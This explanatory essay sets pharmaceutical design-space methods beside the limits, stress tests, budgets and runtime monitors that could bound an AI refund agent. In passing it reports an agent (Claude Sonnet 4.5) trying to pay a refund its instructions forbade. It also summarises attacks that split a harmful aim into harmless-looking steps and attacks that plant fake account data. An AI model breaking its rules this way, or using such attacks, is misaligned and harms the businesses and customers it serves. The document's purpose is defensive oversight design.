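Drug makers use very different values of R. Hirono and colleagues tried 50, 70 and 90%. An article in the trade magazine BioPharm International recommends enough margin to keep out-of-specification results below 100 per million, which corresponds to an R of 99.99%. The lower values are easier to accept when a company tests every batch before release, because the test should catch most failures and the company then loses only the batch. An agent that acts without sign-off may have no later check, in which case every failure affects someone.

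For routine losses, the shop can derive R from the cost of the sign-off it wants to drop. Let s be the cost of one review, c the share of wrong payments that the manager would stop, and L the loss from a wrong payment. On average, a review saves (1 − R) × c × L. Sign-off stops being worth its cost when R reaches:

R = 1 − s ÷ (c × L)

Suppose a review takes two minutes and costs one euro, and the manager stops half of the wrong payments. For a 40-euro refund, R is 95%. At that rate, an agent making 20 refunds a day would get one wrong, and the manager would spend 20 euros' worth of time on reviews to save an average of 20 euros. For a 400-euro refund, R rises to 99.5%. Armesto and Kolb propose a threshold that depends on severity but don't give values for it. These figures offer some, although their threshold applies to confidence in a single action and R is a success rate over many.

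The result depends heavily on how good the manager's review is. If she stops only one wrong payment in seven, which is the lower end of the range found in experiments, R for the 400-euro refund falls to about 98%, because an inattentive reviewer is easier to replace. The formula also leaves out indirect costs, such as customers who lose trust or fraudsters who tell others, so the shop may reasonably keep its stricter limit of ten wrong payments per thousand even for small refunds.

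Making an action easier to undo lowers L, and can save more work than testing it further. If the shop pays refunds as store credit that it can cancel for a week, and recovers nine tenths of what it wrongly pays, the expected loss on a wrongly paid 400-euro refund falls to 40 euros. R then drops from 99.5% to 95%, and the number of clean trials needed to support it drops from about 600 to 60.

By the same arithmetic, testing becomes impractical when a mistake could be very expensive. Suppose the agent could also delete the customer database, at a cost of a million euros. With the same review, R would have to be 99.9998%, and the shop would need about 1.5 million clean, independent trials. Even these requirements are too lenient, because a loss that could close the business doesn't average out over many actions. The shop would do better to remove the delete function from the agent's tools or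 keep a backup that the agent can't reach. If the agent needs to delete such data, a person should approve each deletion.

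## Must the point of failure be found before the region is approved?

Tests inside a region show how often a process or an agent succeeds there, but not how close it is to failing. To find out, a company runs an edge-of-failure study, moving the process settings beyond the intended range until a quality attribute fails. It then sets the region's boundary some way inside that point.

### Warming a sugar solution until it collapses

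To freeze-dry a drug, a company freezes a solution of it in vials and lowers the pressure so that the ice turns directly into vapour, leaving a dry, porous cake. A warmer product dries faster, but above a certain temperature the cake visibly collapses. The factory controls the product's temperature indirectly, by setting the temperature of the shelf under the vials and the pressure in the chamber.

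Assegehegn, Brito-de la Fuente and colleagues (2019), in *An Experimental-Based Approach to Construct the Process Design Space*, dried a frozen sample of a 10% solution of trehalose, a sugar, under a microscope while slowly warming it. The structure was intact at −28.5°C, began to give way at −28.0°C and had collapsed at −27.5°C. They set −28.5°C as the warmest acceptable temperature, one degree below collapse.

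They then ran a freeze-dryer at 19 combinations of chamber pressure (0.05 to 0.20 millibars) and shelf temperature (−5 to −30°C), with 176 vials per run. Vials at the front edge of the shelf were the warmest, so they used these to draw the boundary. Five of the results show how the two settings interact.

| Chamber pressure (millibars) | Shelf temperature | Average product temperature, front edge | Ice removed per vial per hour, front edge |
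|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −25°C | −32.1°C | 0.129 g |
| 0.10 | −20°C | −31.7°C | 0.156 g |
| 0.20 | −30°C | −31.7°C | 0.078 g |
| 0.20 | −25°C | −29.8°C | 0.138 g |
| 0.20 | −20°C | −28.9°C | 0.193 g |

Warming the shelf from −25 to −20°C raised the product's temperature by 0.4 degrees at the lower pressure and 0.9 degrees at the higher one. At any given pressure, the product's temperature rose almost linearly with the shelf's. The team had found the point of failure in a droplet, so they could use this relationship to calculate which combinations of shelf temperature and pressure would keep the product below −28.5°C. They did not have to ruin a batch at every pressure to find those settings.

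One degree is a narrow margin. *Practical Advice on Scientific Design of Freeze-Drying Process* (Tchessalov, Maglio and colleagues, 2023) endorses an older rule of 5°C if drying takes less than ten hours, 3°C if it takes between ten hours and two days, and 2°C if it takes longer. *Recommended Best Practices for Lyophilization Validation* (Jameel, Alexeenko and colleagues, 2021) also recommends a few degrees, because vials at the edge of a shelf run warmer than the rest. Assegehegn and colleagues had already based their limit on those vials, which makes their smaller margin easier to defend. A wider margin would also have slowed the drying.

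Where the edge lies depends on what counts as failure. Tchessalov and colleagues cite studies in which a collapsed product kept its potency, so a company that cares only about potency might find the edge at a higher temperature than one that also wants an intact cake. The shop would likewise have to define failure before testing its refund agent. It could choose the first wrong payment, or a rate above ten wrong payments per thousand.

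### A boundary where testing stopped

ICH Q8(R2), in the version issued by FDA, says that finding the edge of failure can be helpful, but that neither finding it nor demonstrating how the process fails is essential to establishing a design space. A company may stop testing while every result still passes. The boundary then marks where testing ended, and failure could begin just beyond it or much further away. Some boundaries are supported by even less evidence because, according to BioPharm International, a design space is often extrapolated from a fitted model.

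In a freeze-drying example described by Jameel and colleagues, a company finds a shelf temperature and pressure that work, then repeats the process with the shelf 5°C warmer and cooler and the pressure slightly higher and lower. If the product passes each time, the tested ranges become the operating region. Jameel and colleagues accept that this can produce a perfectly good process, but object that the company may not know where the product fails if a machine fault later takes a batch outside the tested range.

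They also warn that such tests can give "a false sense of security" when the changes in settings barely affect the product's temperature. In the trehalose results, for example, a shelf at −20°C with a pressure of 0.10 millibars and a shelf at −30°C with 0.20 millibars both left the front-edge vials at −31.7°C, so testing only those two conditions would not have shown how the product tolerates heat.

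Companies have a practical reason to look for the edge when a process performs best near it. In *Probabilistic design spaces from small DoEs*, Overgaard, Papadakis and colleagues (2026) studied a reaction used to make a peptide drug, at pH 10.5 to 12.5 and −3 to 10°C. The product had to be at least 70% pure, with no more than 2% of one group of impurities. Because the reaction rates were uncertain, they treated the edge as a gradual transition and drew the boundary where their model gave a 97.5% chance of meeting each limit.

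The method picks new experiments close to the predicted edge of the region, where each result is most useful for locating the actual edge. Thirteen experiments were enough, compared with 18 in a conventional plan. The largest rectangle that fitted inside the region had an area of about 4.6 (pH units multiplied by degrees), but the one centred on the best yield had an area of about 1.8. The company had to trade yield against room for error, and it needed to know where the edge was to see that trade-off.

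### What a narrow range hides

Luciani and colleagues report that European reviewers worried that studying a setting over a narrow range can hide both the setting's effect and how far the range is from the point of failure. But a manufacturer that always stays within the range may never need to know either.

In the tablet factory, a study that tests only a narrow range of press force can miss its effect on dissolution. Suppose each extra kilonewton lowers dissolution by one percentage point, and batches made at the same force vary with a standard deviation of two points (invented figures). Raising the force from 9 to 11 kilonewtons lowers dissolution by only two points, which is hard to tell from ordinary variation, while raising it from 6 to 18 lowers dissolution by 12 points. *Lifecycle DoE* (Kunzelmann, Wittmann and colleagues, 2024) treats effects larger than three standard deviations,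 here six points, as critical, so force would count as critical only in the wider study.

Whether the point of failure must be known depends on who controls the variable. A tablet press can hold its force between 9 and 11 kilonewtons, so the factory doesn't need to know what happens at 21. Similarly, a shop's payment software can keep refunds below 200 euros, so the shop doesn't need to know how its agent would handle a request for 5,000.

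Customers, however, decide how long, vague or insistent their messages are. The shop could count the pages and send long requests to the manager, but it can't measure vagueness, so it can't promise to stay within the range it tested. For variables it can neither set nor measure, the shop needs to know where the agent starts to fail, even though a drug maker could skip the equivalent study.

### Testing two opposite edges of a capsule process

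A company can also check the boundary itself without going beyond it. Pfizer and the manufacturer Lonza did this for a children's version of the cancer drug Xalkori, which comes as tiny coated pellets in capsules that a carer opens. *Commercialization of the Xalkori Pediatric Multiparticulate Product Using Quality-by-Design Principles* (Bartlett, Culver and colleagues, 2024) describes the filling machine. A vacuum pulls pellets into a dosing tube, and a jet of air (the "air knife") removes the excess from the tube's tip. The main risk is that capsules receive unequal doses.

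The team first tried 19 combinations of six settings, using only about two kilograms of pellets. The variation in capsule weight ranged from 1.73 to 2.83%, but the team wanted no more than 2.5%. They moved the ranges of the three settings that mattered most and ran 16 more tests, in which the variation stayed between 1.26 and 1.86%. They then made a larger demonstration batch in thirds, one at the target and the others at two opposite edges of the operating space.

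| Part of the batch | Depth of pellets (mm) | Vacuum (millibars) | Air knife (millibars) | Variation in capsule weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third, target | 10 | −170 | 450 | 1.9% |
| Middle third, one edge | 9 | −190 | 375 | 1.9% |
| Last third, opposite edge | 11 | −150 | 525 | 2.0% |

The edges were a good choice because the vacuum and the air knife work against each other. The middle third combined a strong vacuum with a weak jet, which can leave too many pellets on the tube. The last third combined a weak vacuum with a strong jet, which could remove too many. Three settings with two limits each have eight extreme combinations. The batch covered only two, but the team had a physical reason to worry about those two.

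The batch supports the operating space up to its edges without showing where failure begins. Bartlett and colleagues still had some idea of the distance to failure because they measured uniformity on a scale. In the earlier tests, even the setting with the most variable weights scored 7.7 on a standard test of dose uniformity that allows up to 15. If the shop tested its agent at the edge of its envelope and every refund was correct, the shop would have no comparable score, since a refund is either right or wrong. To learn how far the agent was from failure, the shop would have to make the test harder until the agent made mistakes.

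### Making the refund agent's work harder in steps

The shop could do this with a graded stress test, which raises one difficulty at a time and records where the agent fails. Four kinds of difficulty seem likely to matter for refunds.

| Difficulty | Possible steps | Example of a breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Length of context | 1, 5, 20 or 100 pages of earlier correspondence | The agent overlooks a refund that the shop has already paid |
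| Ambiguity | The request could refer to one, two, five or ten orders | The agent picks an order without asking |
| Task length | 1, 5, 20 or 50 parcels in one claim | The agent skips a parcel or pays for one twice |
| Conflict between goal and rule | A customer whose refund period has expired asks politely, complains, then threatens to leave | The agent pays anyway to keep the customer happy |

Such a test can start small. If the agent gets 10% of requests wrong at some step, 50 requests have a 99.5% chance of revealing at least one error. Running 50 requests at each of the table's 15 steps would take 750 requests. Lower error rates take more requests to detect. At a 1% error rate, 50 requests would reveal no errors about three times in five.

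Suppose the agent makes no errors with up to 20 pages of correspondence but nine errors in 50 with 100 pages. The shop could try 60 pages next, then 40 or 80 depending on the result, halving the gap each time. This search assumes that errors, once they begin, become more common as the correspondence grows.

The shop should also repeat the search with different letters, because the agent may fail at 90 pages with one letter and at 35 with another. The letters that fail earliest are like the warm vials at the front of the shelf, and the boundary should be set some margin below the page counts at which they fail. If the shop chose 20 pages, it would then run the larger test of 1,000 requests at that length. It would also need to test the difficulties together, since 20 pages of correspondence might be harmless with one possible order but confusing with five.

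Testing only an easy case and a hard one isn't enough to place a boundary. Claude Code's auto mode missed far more risky actions in the ambiguous scenarios that Machine Heart reported than in Anthropic's test. But the two tests also used different actions, so the gap doesn't show how much vagueness matters. A graded test would keep the actions the same and make only the user's instructions vaguer, one step at a time.

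An agent's failures in a simulation also waste little time or money. A drug maker may spoil expensive material to find where a process fails, and each experiment on Overgaard and colleagues' reaction could take up to 17 hours. The shop's agent can make thousands of mistakes with imaginary money. This weakens the main practical excuse for skipping the study.

### Can the shop trust the gaps between its tests?

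Drug makers don't test every setting. They use a fitted curve to estimate results between the settings they tested, which works because in physical processes a small change in a setting usually causes a small change in the result. Kunzelmann and colleagues, for example, fit equations with squared and cubed terms, which give curves without sudden jumps. They also check whether at least 90% of their experiments fall within the range predicted to contain 90% of results.

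Physics and chemistry often explain the curve as well. Heat flow connects the shelf's temperature to the vial's, so a freeze-drying team has reason to trust the curve between two tested points. Sharp changes do occur, such as the collapse of the cake. *Working within the Design Space* (von Stosch, Schenkendorf and colleagues, 2020) argues that a process operated close to such a change would typically vary a lot from run to run, and so would not be robust.

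A little arithmetic shows how much depends on smoothness. Suppose the agent's error rate is e₁ at one tested amount and e₂ at another, the two amounts are d euros apart, and the rate never changes by more than k per euro. The highest rate that could occur between them is then:

(e₁ + e₂) ÷ 2 + k × d ÷ 2

In this example, the agent gets 0.2% of 40-euro refunds and 0.4% of 80-euro refunds wrong. If k is 0.02 percentage points per euro, the error rate can't exceed 0.7% for any amount in between, which is below the shop's limit of 1%. But if the shop doesn't know k, the two results don't rule out any error rate at 60 euros. A freeze-drying team can estimate its k from heat flow and many measurements. For an agent, no comparable theory connects the size of a refund to the chance of a mistake.

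Wording is a harder problem because of the sensitivity to small changes that Reid and colleagues note. Wording also has no scale, so no sentence lies halfway between "Please refund my order" and "I want my money back" in the way that a pressure of 0.15 millibars lies halfway between 0.10 and 0.20. The shop can't draw a curve through tested sentences, so it has to sample many sentences.

The average error rate over many wordings may still change smoothly with something the shop can measure. If one letter starts to cause errors at 35 pages of correspondence, another at 50 and another at 90, the agent's response to each letter changes abruptly, but the share of letters that cause errors rises gradually. The shop could then reasonably estimate the error rate at 45 pages from tests at 40 and 50. The estimate would apply to letters like those in the sample, but would be a poor guide to any particular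 letter.

Even the average can jump if all the letters fail at the same point. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the software around it may drop or shorten older messages when a conversation exceeds that limit. If one of those messages recorded an earlier refund, the agent loses that information in every such case. Number formats could cause another jump. A request for 999 euros contains no comma, but one for 1,000 might. Many European countries use the comma as a decimal mark, so an agent could misread the amount and pay one euro.

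Task length is the most promising variable, because a simple model predicts how errors grow with it. If the agent makes a mistake on each parcel with probability q, independently of the others, its chance of handling a claim for n parcels correctly is (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 0.1%, this is 99% for ten parcels and about 95% for 50. If the agent handles only 80% of 50-parcel claims correctly, something else is going wrong, such as one mistake leading to others. The shop shouldn't use the formula to fill gaps until it has found the cause.

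The shop can test for smoothness the way Kunzelmann and colleagues check their models. It fits a curve to the error rates at some lengths or amounts, predicts the rates at others, and checks those predictions with new tests. Some of the new points should be next to suspected jumps, such as 999 and 1,000 euros. The shop can also reword each request a few times and see whether the agent's decision changes. Frequent changes would be a sign that the agent is close to an edge, as variation between runs is in a factory.

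If the predictions hold, the shop can extend the envelope to the values between those it tested. If they don't, it should limit the envelope to the kinds of request it has sampled well and send the others to the manager.

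## Can permitted steps add up to a forbidden result?

In a static region, whether an action is permitted depends only on its own settings. A 40-euro refund to an old account is inside the region, whatever the agent did an hour earlier. In a dynamic region, it also depends on the steps that led to the action, so the hundredth such refund to one customer can fall outside even though the first was inside. Most published design spaces are static, and so are many of the limits organisations set for agents.

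### Drying along a path

ICH's guideline uses a drying step as an example of a dynamic region. The step must leave the material with 1 to 2% moisture. The design space is a band around the path of temperature or pressure over time. Too many impurities can form above the band, and too many particles can wear away below it. Whether a temperature is acceptable depends on when the dryer reaches it.

Freeze-drying works similarly. As the dry layer in a vial thickens, vapour escapes more slowly and carries away less heat, so the product warms even at constant shelf temperature and pressure. A shelf temperature that is safe in the first hour can be too high in the tenth. Three of the seven dynamic approaches that von Stosch and colleagues list are for this stage.

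Most companies instead use a static equation, which predicts the product's quality from the settings and raw materials. It assumes that the settings stayed constant throughout each experiment. If one batch runs at 50°C and another at 60°C, the company learns how each turns out, but it has no result for a batch that starts at 50°C and ends at 60°C. Yet an approved design space lets the company move between the two. Von Stosch and colleagues ask whether static experiments justify such moves.

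Their alternative uses two equations. The first, a differential equation, gives how fast the process is changing, based on its current condition and settings. The second gives the product's quality from that condition. Together they can model a batch through any sequence of settings. They may also allow more freedom, because a batch can go outside the static limits for a while and still finish with good quality.

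Von Stosch and colleagues don't think the static method is usually dangerous. They say a robust process doesn't run close to a sharp change, and they assume it tolerates temporary movement inside its region.

This is a reasonable assumption for a dryer, where a few minutes at a slightly different temperature may matter little over several hours. It is much weaker for an agent, because payments accumulate, a message can't be taken back once someone has read it, and a customer may deliberately choose the order of requests. An agent can handle every request consistently and still produce a bad result over a hundred of them.

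The shop would therefore need to test sequences as well as single requests. Drug makers do something similar when they change the settings partway through an experiment, which can cut the number of experiments by up to two thirds. But the shop can't test every sequence, because even four types of request allow more than a million sequences of ten.

### Refunds that pass one at a time

Suppose the shop keeps its caps of 200 euros per refund and 4,000 euros a day, and a fraudster claims 40 euros every day for a parcel that supposedly never arrived. Each refund is small and hardly affects the day's total, but after a year the shop has paid one person 14,600 euros.

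Personal data can leak in a similar way. The agent is allowed to look up an order to check a claim and to write to the claimant. If a stalker poses as the customer and asks where the parcel went, the agent could look up the customer's address and put it in the reply. The shop can't easily remove either permission, because ordinary refunds require both. The danger comes from the order of the steps and from the information carried from the first to the second.

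*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) describes how attackers can split a harmful aim into requests that each look plausible, so that the aim becomes apparent only over the whole exchange. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) cites reported success rates above 90% for STAC, a collection of such attacks.

### The last safe exit

Control engineers distinguish between a state that breaks no rule and a state that is safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit the wall, so it has broken no rule, but it can no longer stop in time.

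A safe set S contains only states that break no rule, and it must also meet this condition:

for every state in S, at least one available action leads to another state in S

The next state is also in S, so it has a safe action too, and so on indefinitely. The largest set that meets the condition is called the viability kernel. For the car, it contains the combinations of speed and distance at which full braking can still stop the car before the wall. If the car can slow by 8 metres per second every second, its highest safe speed at 25 metres from the wall is √(2 × 8 × 25) = 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres per hour.

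Even without paying anybody, the refund agent can reach a point where it can no longer avoid a forbidden result. Suppose it may pay at most 4,000 euros a day, and the shop promises to refund every return accepted on Monday by the end of Wednesday. Monday's budget is already spent, so the agent can pay at most 8,000 euros before the deadline.

| Time | Returns accepted on Monday | Has the agent broken a rule? | Can it still keep both rules? |
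|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10:00 | 3,000 euros | No | Yes |
| Monday, 14:00 | 7,900 euros | No | Yes |
| Monday, 14:05 | 8,100 euros | No | No |
| Wednesday, midnight | 8,100 euros, of which it has paid 8,000 | Yes | No |

At 14:05 the agent accepted a 200-euro return, an ordinary action within its limits. From then on it had to either exceed the daily cap or pay someone late. Software that checked only payments would find the problem on Wednesday. To prevent it, the shop has to check each acceptance against this condition:

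amount promised ≤ 4,000 × days left to pay

The condition works only if the agent can do something else when it reaches the limit, such as passing further returns to the manager. A safe set depends on the available actions, and *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) points out that removing permitted actions can break the guarantee. If the shop barred the agent from passing returns to the manager on Mondays, its envelope would be stricter but less safe. In Spera's model of permissions, by contrast, removing a capability never makes a safe system unsafe. That model covers only harm from what an agent can do, so it leaves out cases like the Monday ban.

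*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applied the condition to AI agents. In one test, an agent had to bring a shopping cart under 50 dollars and could remove only five items before checkout. A small language model removed items without accounting for the expensive ones that would remain. Each removal lowered the total, but the cart was still over budget after the fifth. A model that Pandya and colleagues had trained on the eventual outcome succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the same model without that training. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven without special training, and eight carts are too few to rank the models.

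Pandya and colleagues' driving simulation is better evidence that a monitor has to look beyond the next step. One monitor was trained to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash. It was paired with a recovery program that, driving alone, reached the goal safely in 81.9% of runs. The pair still did little better than the unprotected agents because the monitor handed over control too late. A monitor trained on longer-term consequences had the highest success rate with all three agents tested.

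Calculating the largest safe set is rarely practical, because the work grows exponentially with the number of variables, as *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes. Four variables with ten possible values each give 10,000 states, and ten such variables give 10 billion. Engineers often have the software check instead, before allowing an action, that a known emergency manoeuvre would still work afterwards. For the refund agent, the manoeuvre could be to stop accepting returns, pay what it has promised and give the rest to the manager. Software can easily forecast whether the money will last, but not how customers will respond.

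### Budgets that run over time

A cumulative budget limits the total effect of many actions. Suppose the shop allows each customer 300 euros of refunds without review in any 90 days. The fraudster who claims 40 euros a day then gets seven refunds, and the eighth claim goes to the manager. By then the shop has lost 280 euros, compared with 14,600 over a year without the budget.

If the daily budget resets at midnight, the agent can pay 4,000 euros at 23:55 and another 4,000 ten minutes later, so the software should add up payments over the previous 24 hours instead. The fraudster may also open several accounts. A limit per bank account or delivery address would catch some of these, but it would also combine the claims of honest people who share a house.

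Kekatos and colleagues wrote a similar rule for equipment in a building. It flags a third action within six hours. An existing log-checking program applied the rule correctly in tests that used only logs the researchers had written themselves. This shows that software can enforce such a limit, but not what the limit should be. The shop can use its own refund records to choose the number. If 2% of honest customers exceeded 300 euros in refunds over 90 days, the manager can estimate how many extra reviews the budget would cause.

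### Rules over the whole history

Some dangerous sequences involve little money, so a budget won't stop them. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that checks every proposed action against everything the agent has done so far. A developer writes rules such as "confirm the customer's identity before opening an order". A logic program then determines whether the next action would break a rule. If it would, the language model has to propose another.

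One of their rules allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. In a test, a simulated customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue the refund although its instructions forbade it. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Google that writes new rules for each task. Before the agent starts, a language model reads only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and produces a pattern of permitted actions. If a user asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, the pattern requires the agent to list the transactions first. The agent may then pay only a person and an amount that appear in the list. A plain list of permitted tools would let it send any amount to anybody.

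Both groups measured how many tasks their agents completed with and without the rules.

| System and model | Tasks | Completed without rules | Completed with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 115 in retail | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 with an airline | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Agent-C, GPT-5 | 115 in retail | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Agent-C, GPT-5 | 50 with an airline | 38.0% | 42.8% |
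| Sapien, four models | 97 short office, travel and banking tasks | Baseline | 1 to 5 fewer, depending on the model |
| Sapien, four models | 80 attempts at longer tasks | 45 | 43 |

Agent-C seems to improve performance partly because Kamath and colleagues gave credit only for tasks that an agent completed without breaking a rule, so the unrestricted agents lost points for violations. Sapien's small losses more directly measure how much rules reduce performance. Some of these losses came from wrong guesses about data that the rule-writing model hadn't been given. For example, a rule expected "London Luxury Hotel" when the database contained "London Luxury".

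Agents with Agent-C followed the rules in every test, including 34 scenarios in which a simulated user tried to make them misbehave. The design should guarantee this, since the logic program blocks any action that breaks a rule. The tests don't show that the rules are complete. Kamath and colleagues translated them from written policies that came with the tasks, and a shop would have to write its own.

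Tiffany and colleagues used a harder security test. They assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and asked whether any permitted sequence of steps could achieve the attacker's goal. On the short tasks, Sapien ruled out 93 to 95% of 949 attacks, compared with 83 to 87% for a list of permitted tools. On the longer tasks, where the attackers' goals needed the same tools as the user's task, Sapien ruled out 65% of 212 attacks with one model, and the list ruled out 32%.

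Most of the remaining attacks depended on the content of a message or file, which a fixed rule can't evaluate. In the stalker's case, for example, a rule can require the agent to reply only to the email address on the order, but the reply still reveals where the customer lives if the stalker has access to that mailbox. The shop could instead limit the agent to standard messages with no space for an address.

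Sapien also slows the agent down. Long tasks took 679 seconds on average, compared with 548 without it, and short tasks took 66 to 144 seconds, compared with 12 to 62. Most of the delay came from writing the rules. The shop could avoid it by writing one set of rules for all refunds, since the fixed checks take less than a thousandth of a second per step. A single set would also suit advance approval better, because with Sapien nobody reviews the rules for a task before the agent acts on them.

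### Tracing a payee to its source

Two payments can look identical but differ in where the agent found the account number. To test whether a rule could use this difference, Kekatos and colleagues analyzed recordings of agents doing banking tasks. A rule that flagged every transfer caught 79% of successful attacks but raised an alarm in 11 of 25 harmless runs. A second rule, which flagged only transfers to people who had never appeared in the user's account data, caught 70% of the attacks and raised six false alarms. In another 700 harmless runs, the second rule avoided 75 of the first rule's false alarms and added none.

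These figures count alarms in old recordings, so they don't measure how many tasks an agent would have failed. A blocked agent might have found another way to finish.

The rule also depends on accurate records. An attacker may be able to plant text that looks like account data, making a false payee seem familiar. Kekatos and colleagues stopped the versions of this attack they tried by trusting only results from lookups the agent had made itself. This caused no extra false alarms, but it wouldn't help if an attacker controlled the database.

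Checking any rule about history requires a record of that history. The three collections of recordings that Kekatos and colleagues examined did not include the times of actions and included almost no approvals. A company that wants to use such rules should log when each action happened, where its data came from, and exactly which payee and amount a person approved.

### Going back to a saved state

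A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system. Restoring that copy after a mistake is called rollback, and it lets people safely undo actions they otherwise couldn't. If the agent changes the wrong 50 orders, the shop can restore the order database from an hour earlier.

None of the experiments above tested rollback, which restores the shop's database but doesn't bring back money from the bank. It can also cause new losses. The restored database has no record of the refunds that the agent paid during the last hour, so the agent may pay them again. Before restarting the agent, the shop would have to compare its records with the bank's.

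Delaying the irreversible step is safer. If the manager releases each day's payments in the evening, the shop can undo everything until then, and the manager would probably notice five refunds to the same address.

### Several agents and one budget

Software that checks a shared budget can fail even if every agent follows the rules. Suppose two refund agents share the 4,000-euro daily budget and 300 euros remain. Both check the balance at the same moment, and each pays a 200-euro refund. Each refund was within the budget when the agent checked, but together they exceed it by 100 euros.

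The shop could give each agent 2,000 euros of its own. This is simple, but one agent may have to escalate while the other has money left. Alternatively, a central ledger could handle one request at a time and reserve the money before either agent pays. The first agent would reserve 200 euros, and the second would find only 100 left. The ledger would also have to release a reservation if the payment failed.

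Agents with different jobs can conflict too. Cuneo and colleagues give the example of a bank's assistant that invests money already reserved for a bill, and they want approval to cover the sequence and total exposure of an agent's actions. In the shop, one agent might refund a customer for a late parcel while another sends the same customer an apology voucher. Each agent would be within its own limits, so the shop needs its agents to share a history of each complaint as well as a budget.

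A ledger works only for agents that have to use it. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations agree on common rules, and open environments with no central authority. Suppose a customer's AI agent files claims with the shop, the courier and the credit card company for the same lost parcel. Each company's agent might find the claim valid and pay it, so the customer would be paid three times. No company's records would show the duplicate payments unless all three agreed to share their claims.

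## Does a region proven in tests hold in real use?

Evidence for a region usually comes from a cheaper setting than the one where the region will apply. A drug company runs most of its experiments in small laboratory equipment, and a shop would test its refund agent largely on made-up requests. Both then have to show that the results hold in real use.

### From two litres to 12,000

A scale-down model is a small laboratory version of a production step. To make an antibody, for example, a company grows cells in a stirred vessel. It won't risk a 12,000-litre batch to learn what a warmer temperature does, so it tests the warmer temperature in a two-litre vessel.

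If the large vessel has the same shape as the small one, it is about 18 times as wide and as tall, with 6,000 times the volume but only 330 times the wall area. Each litre therefore has about one eighteenth as much wall to carry away the heat that the cells produce. Stirring also changes with size, as this invented example shows.

| | 2 litres | 12,000 litres, same stirring speed | 12,000 litres, same tip speed |
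|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the stirrer | 5 cm | 91 cm | 91 cm |
| Revolutions per minute | 200 | 200 | 11 |
| Speed of the stirrer's tip | 0.5 m/s | 9.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| Time to blend in an added liquid | Baseline | About the same | About 18 times as long |

At the same number of revolutions per minute, the tip of the larger stirrer moves 18 times as fast as the smaller one's and may damage the cells. Slowing it to 11 matches the smaller stirrer's tip speed, but acid or sugar then takes much longer to spread, and cells near the inlet are exposed to it undiluted.

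FDA's *Q8(R2) Pharmaceutical Development* (2009), the American edition of the ICH guideline, allows a company to develop a design space at any scale. The company must justify the design space's relevance to full-size production and discuss the risks of scaling up. If the design space is to cover several scales, the company should describe it in scale-independent terms. For a product that stirring can damage, it could limit the shear rate (how sharply the liquid's speed changes over a short distance) instead of the stirring speed. Such a limit controls only the effect that the chosen variable describes. Matching the stirrer's tip speed across scales, for example, roughly matches the highest shear rate but does not keep the blending time the same.

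### Checking the region at full size

EMA and FDA's *Questions and Answers on Design Space Verification* (2013) sets out how a company should check a region on production equipment. The advice came from a joint pilot programme that received only 16 requests in five years (EMA, 2017).

A company doesn't have to repeat its laboratory experiments or check the whole region at full scale. Its first full-scale checks often cover only settings at or near the target. The regulators accept this, but warn that a later move to an unchecked part of the region may carry higher or unknown risks, because the effects of scale or the model's assumptions could matter more there. The company should therefore keep verifying the region over the product's life, with extra measurements where the risk warrants them. If it can show that the region doesn't depend on scale, it can skip these steps.

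The verification plan lists the scale-dependent settings whose effects the company hasn't yet checked at full size. For each, it describes the harm the setting could do, whether existing controls would deal with it, and any additional controls. European regulators want the plan in the application, while the FDA expects to find it at the factory. If a new part of the region produces bad results, the fault may be in the region, the company's risk assessment, or the plan. The company has to report any resulting change to the boundary.

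A company can therefore have approval for a whole design space even though it has checked only a small part of it at full scale. The shop's envelope might likewise allow 200-euro refunds when the shop has paid only 40-euro ones. The shop should treat its first 200-euro refunds as a further test.

### How Perjeta lost its design space

Luciani and colleagues describe the review of Perjeta, Roche's antibody for breast cancer. Roche based its proposed design space partly on scale-down models, so the reviewers had to decide how far to trust those models.

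The company ran small and full-size equipment at the normal target settings and compared the average of each quality attribute. It counted a difference as unimportant if it fell within an "equivalence band", whose width was 10% of either the full-scale average or the distance from that average to the limit of the attribute's target range.

Suppose an impurity averages 2.0% at full scale and the limit is 3.0% (invented figures). The first method gives a band of ±0.2 percentage points, and the second gives ±0.1. If the experiments show that the true difference between the scales is between 0.02 and 0.18 points, the scales are equivalent under the wider band. If the range is −0.05 to 0.25 instead, the scales are probably equivalent, but the company hasn't shown it.

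Regulators accepted the 10% bands, mainly because the company had used most of these models for years to develop other approved antibodies. The company had sorted its comparisons into equivalence, probable equivalence, probable non-equivalence and non-equivalence, but the regulators treated only the first as evidence that an attribute didn't depend on scale.

For the other attributes, the company proposed a correction factor equal to the difference between the small-scale and full-scale averages. Luciani and colleagues report that regulators disagreed on whether to accept such corrections. The company measured the difference at the target settings, but a design space extends well beyond them. For example, the large vessel might give 0.3 points more impurity at the target but 0.8 points more at a higher temperature. A constant correction of 0.3 points could then make a failing combination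 of settings look acceptable.

The correction also affected which process settings the company classed as critical. The company divided each setting's effect on a quality attribute by the variation allowed in that attribute, and applied cut-offs of 0.10 and 0.33 to the resulting "impact ratio". A setting that shifts the impurity by 0.3 points when 1.0 is allowed has a ratio of 0.30. If the large vessel's higher impurity leaves room for only 0.7, the ratio rises to 0.43, above the upper cut-off.

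QbDWorks' *Why the 1st Biologics QbD submission Failed* reprints long extracts from the European assessment report, though it attributes the refusal to the FDA. The assessors endorsed the principles behind the design space but objected that flaws in the statistical models could bias the estimated effects, and that the correction for scale could give inaccurate predictions. These and other issues led to a "Major Objection" at days 120 and 180 of the review, which ruled out approval of the design space, and the company withdrew it.

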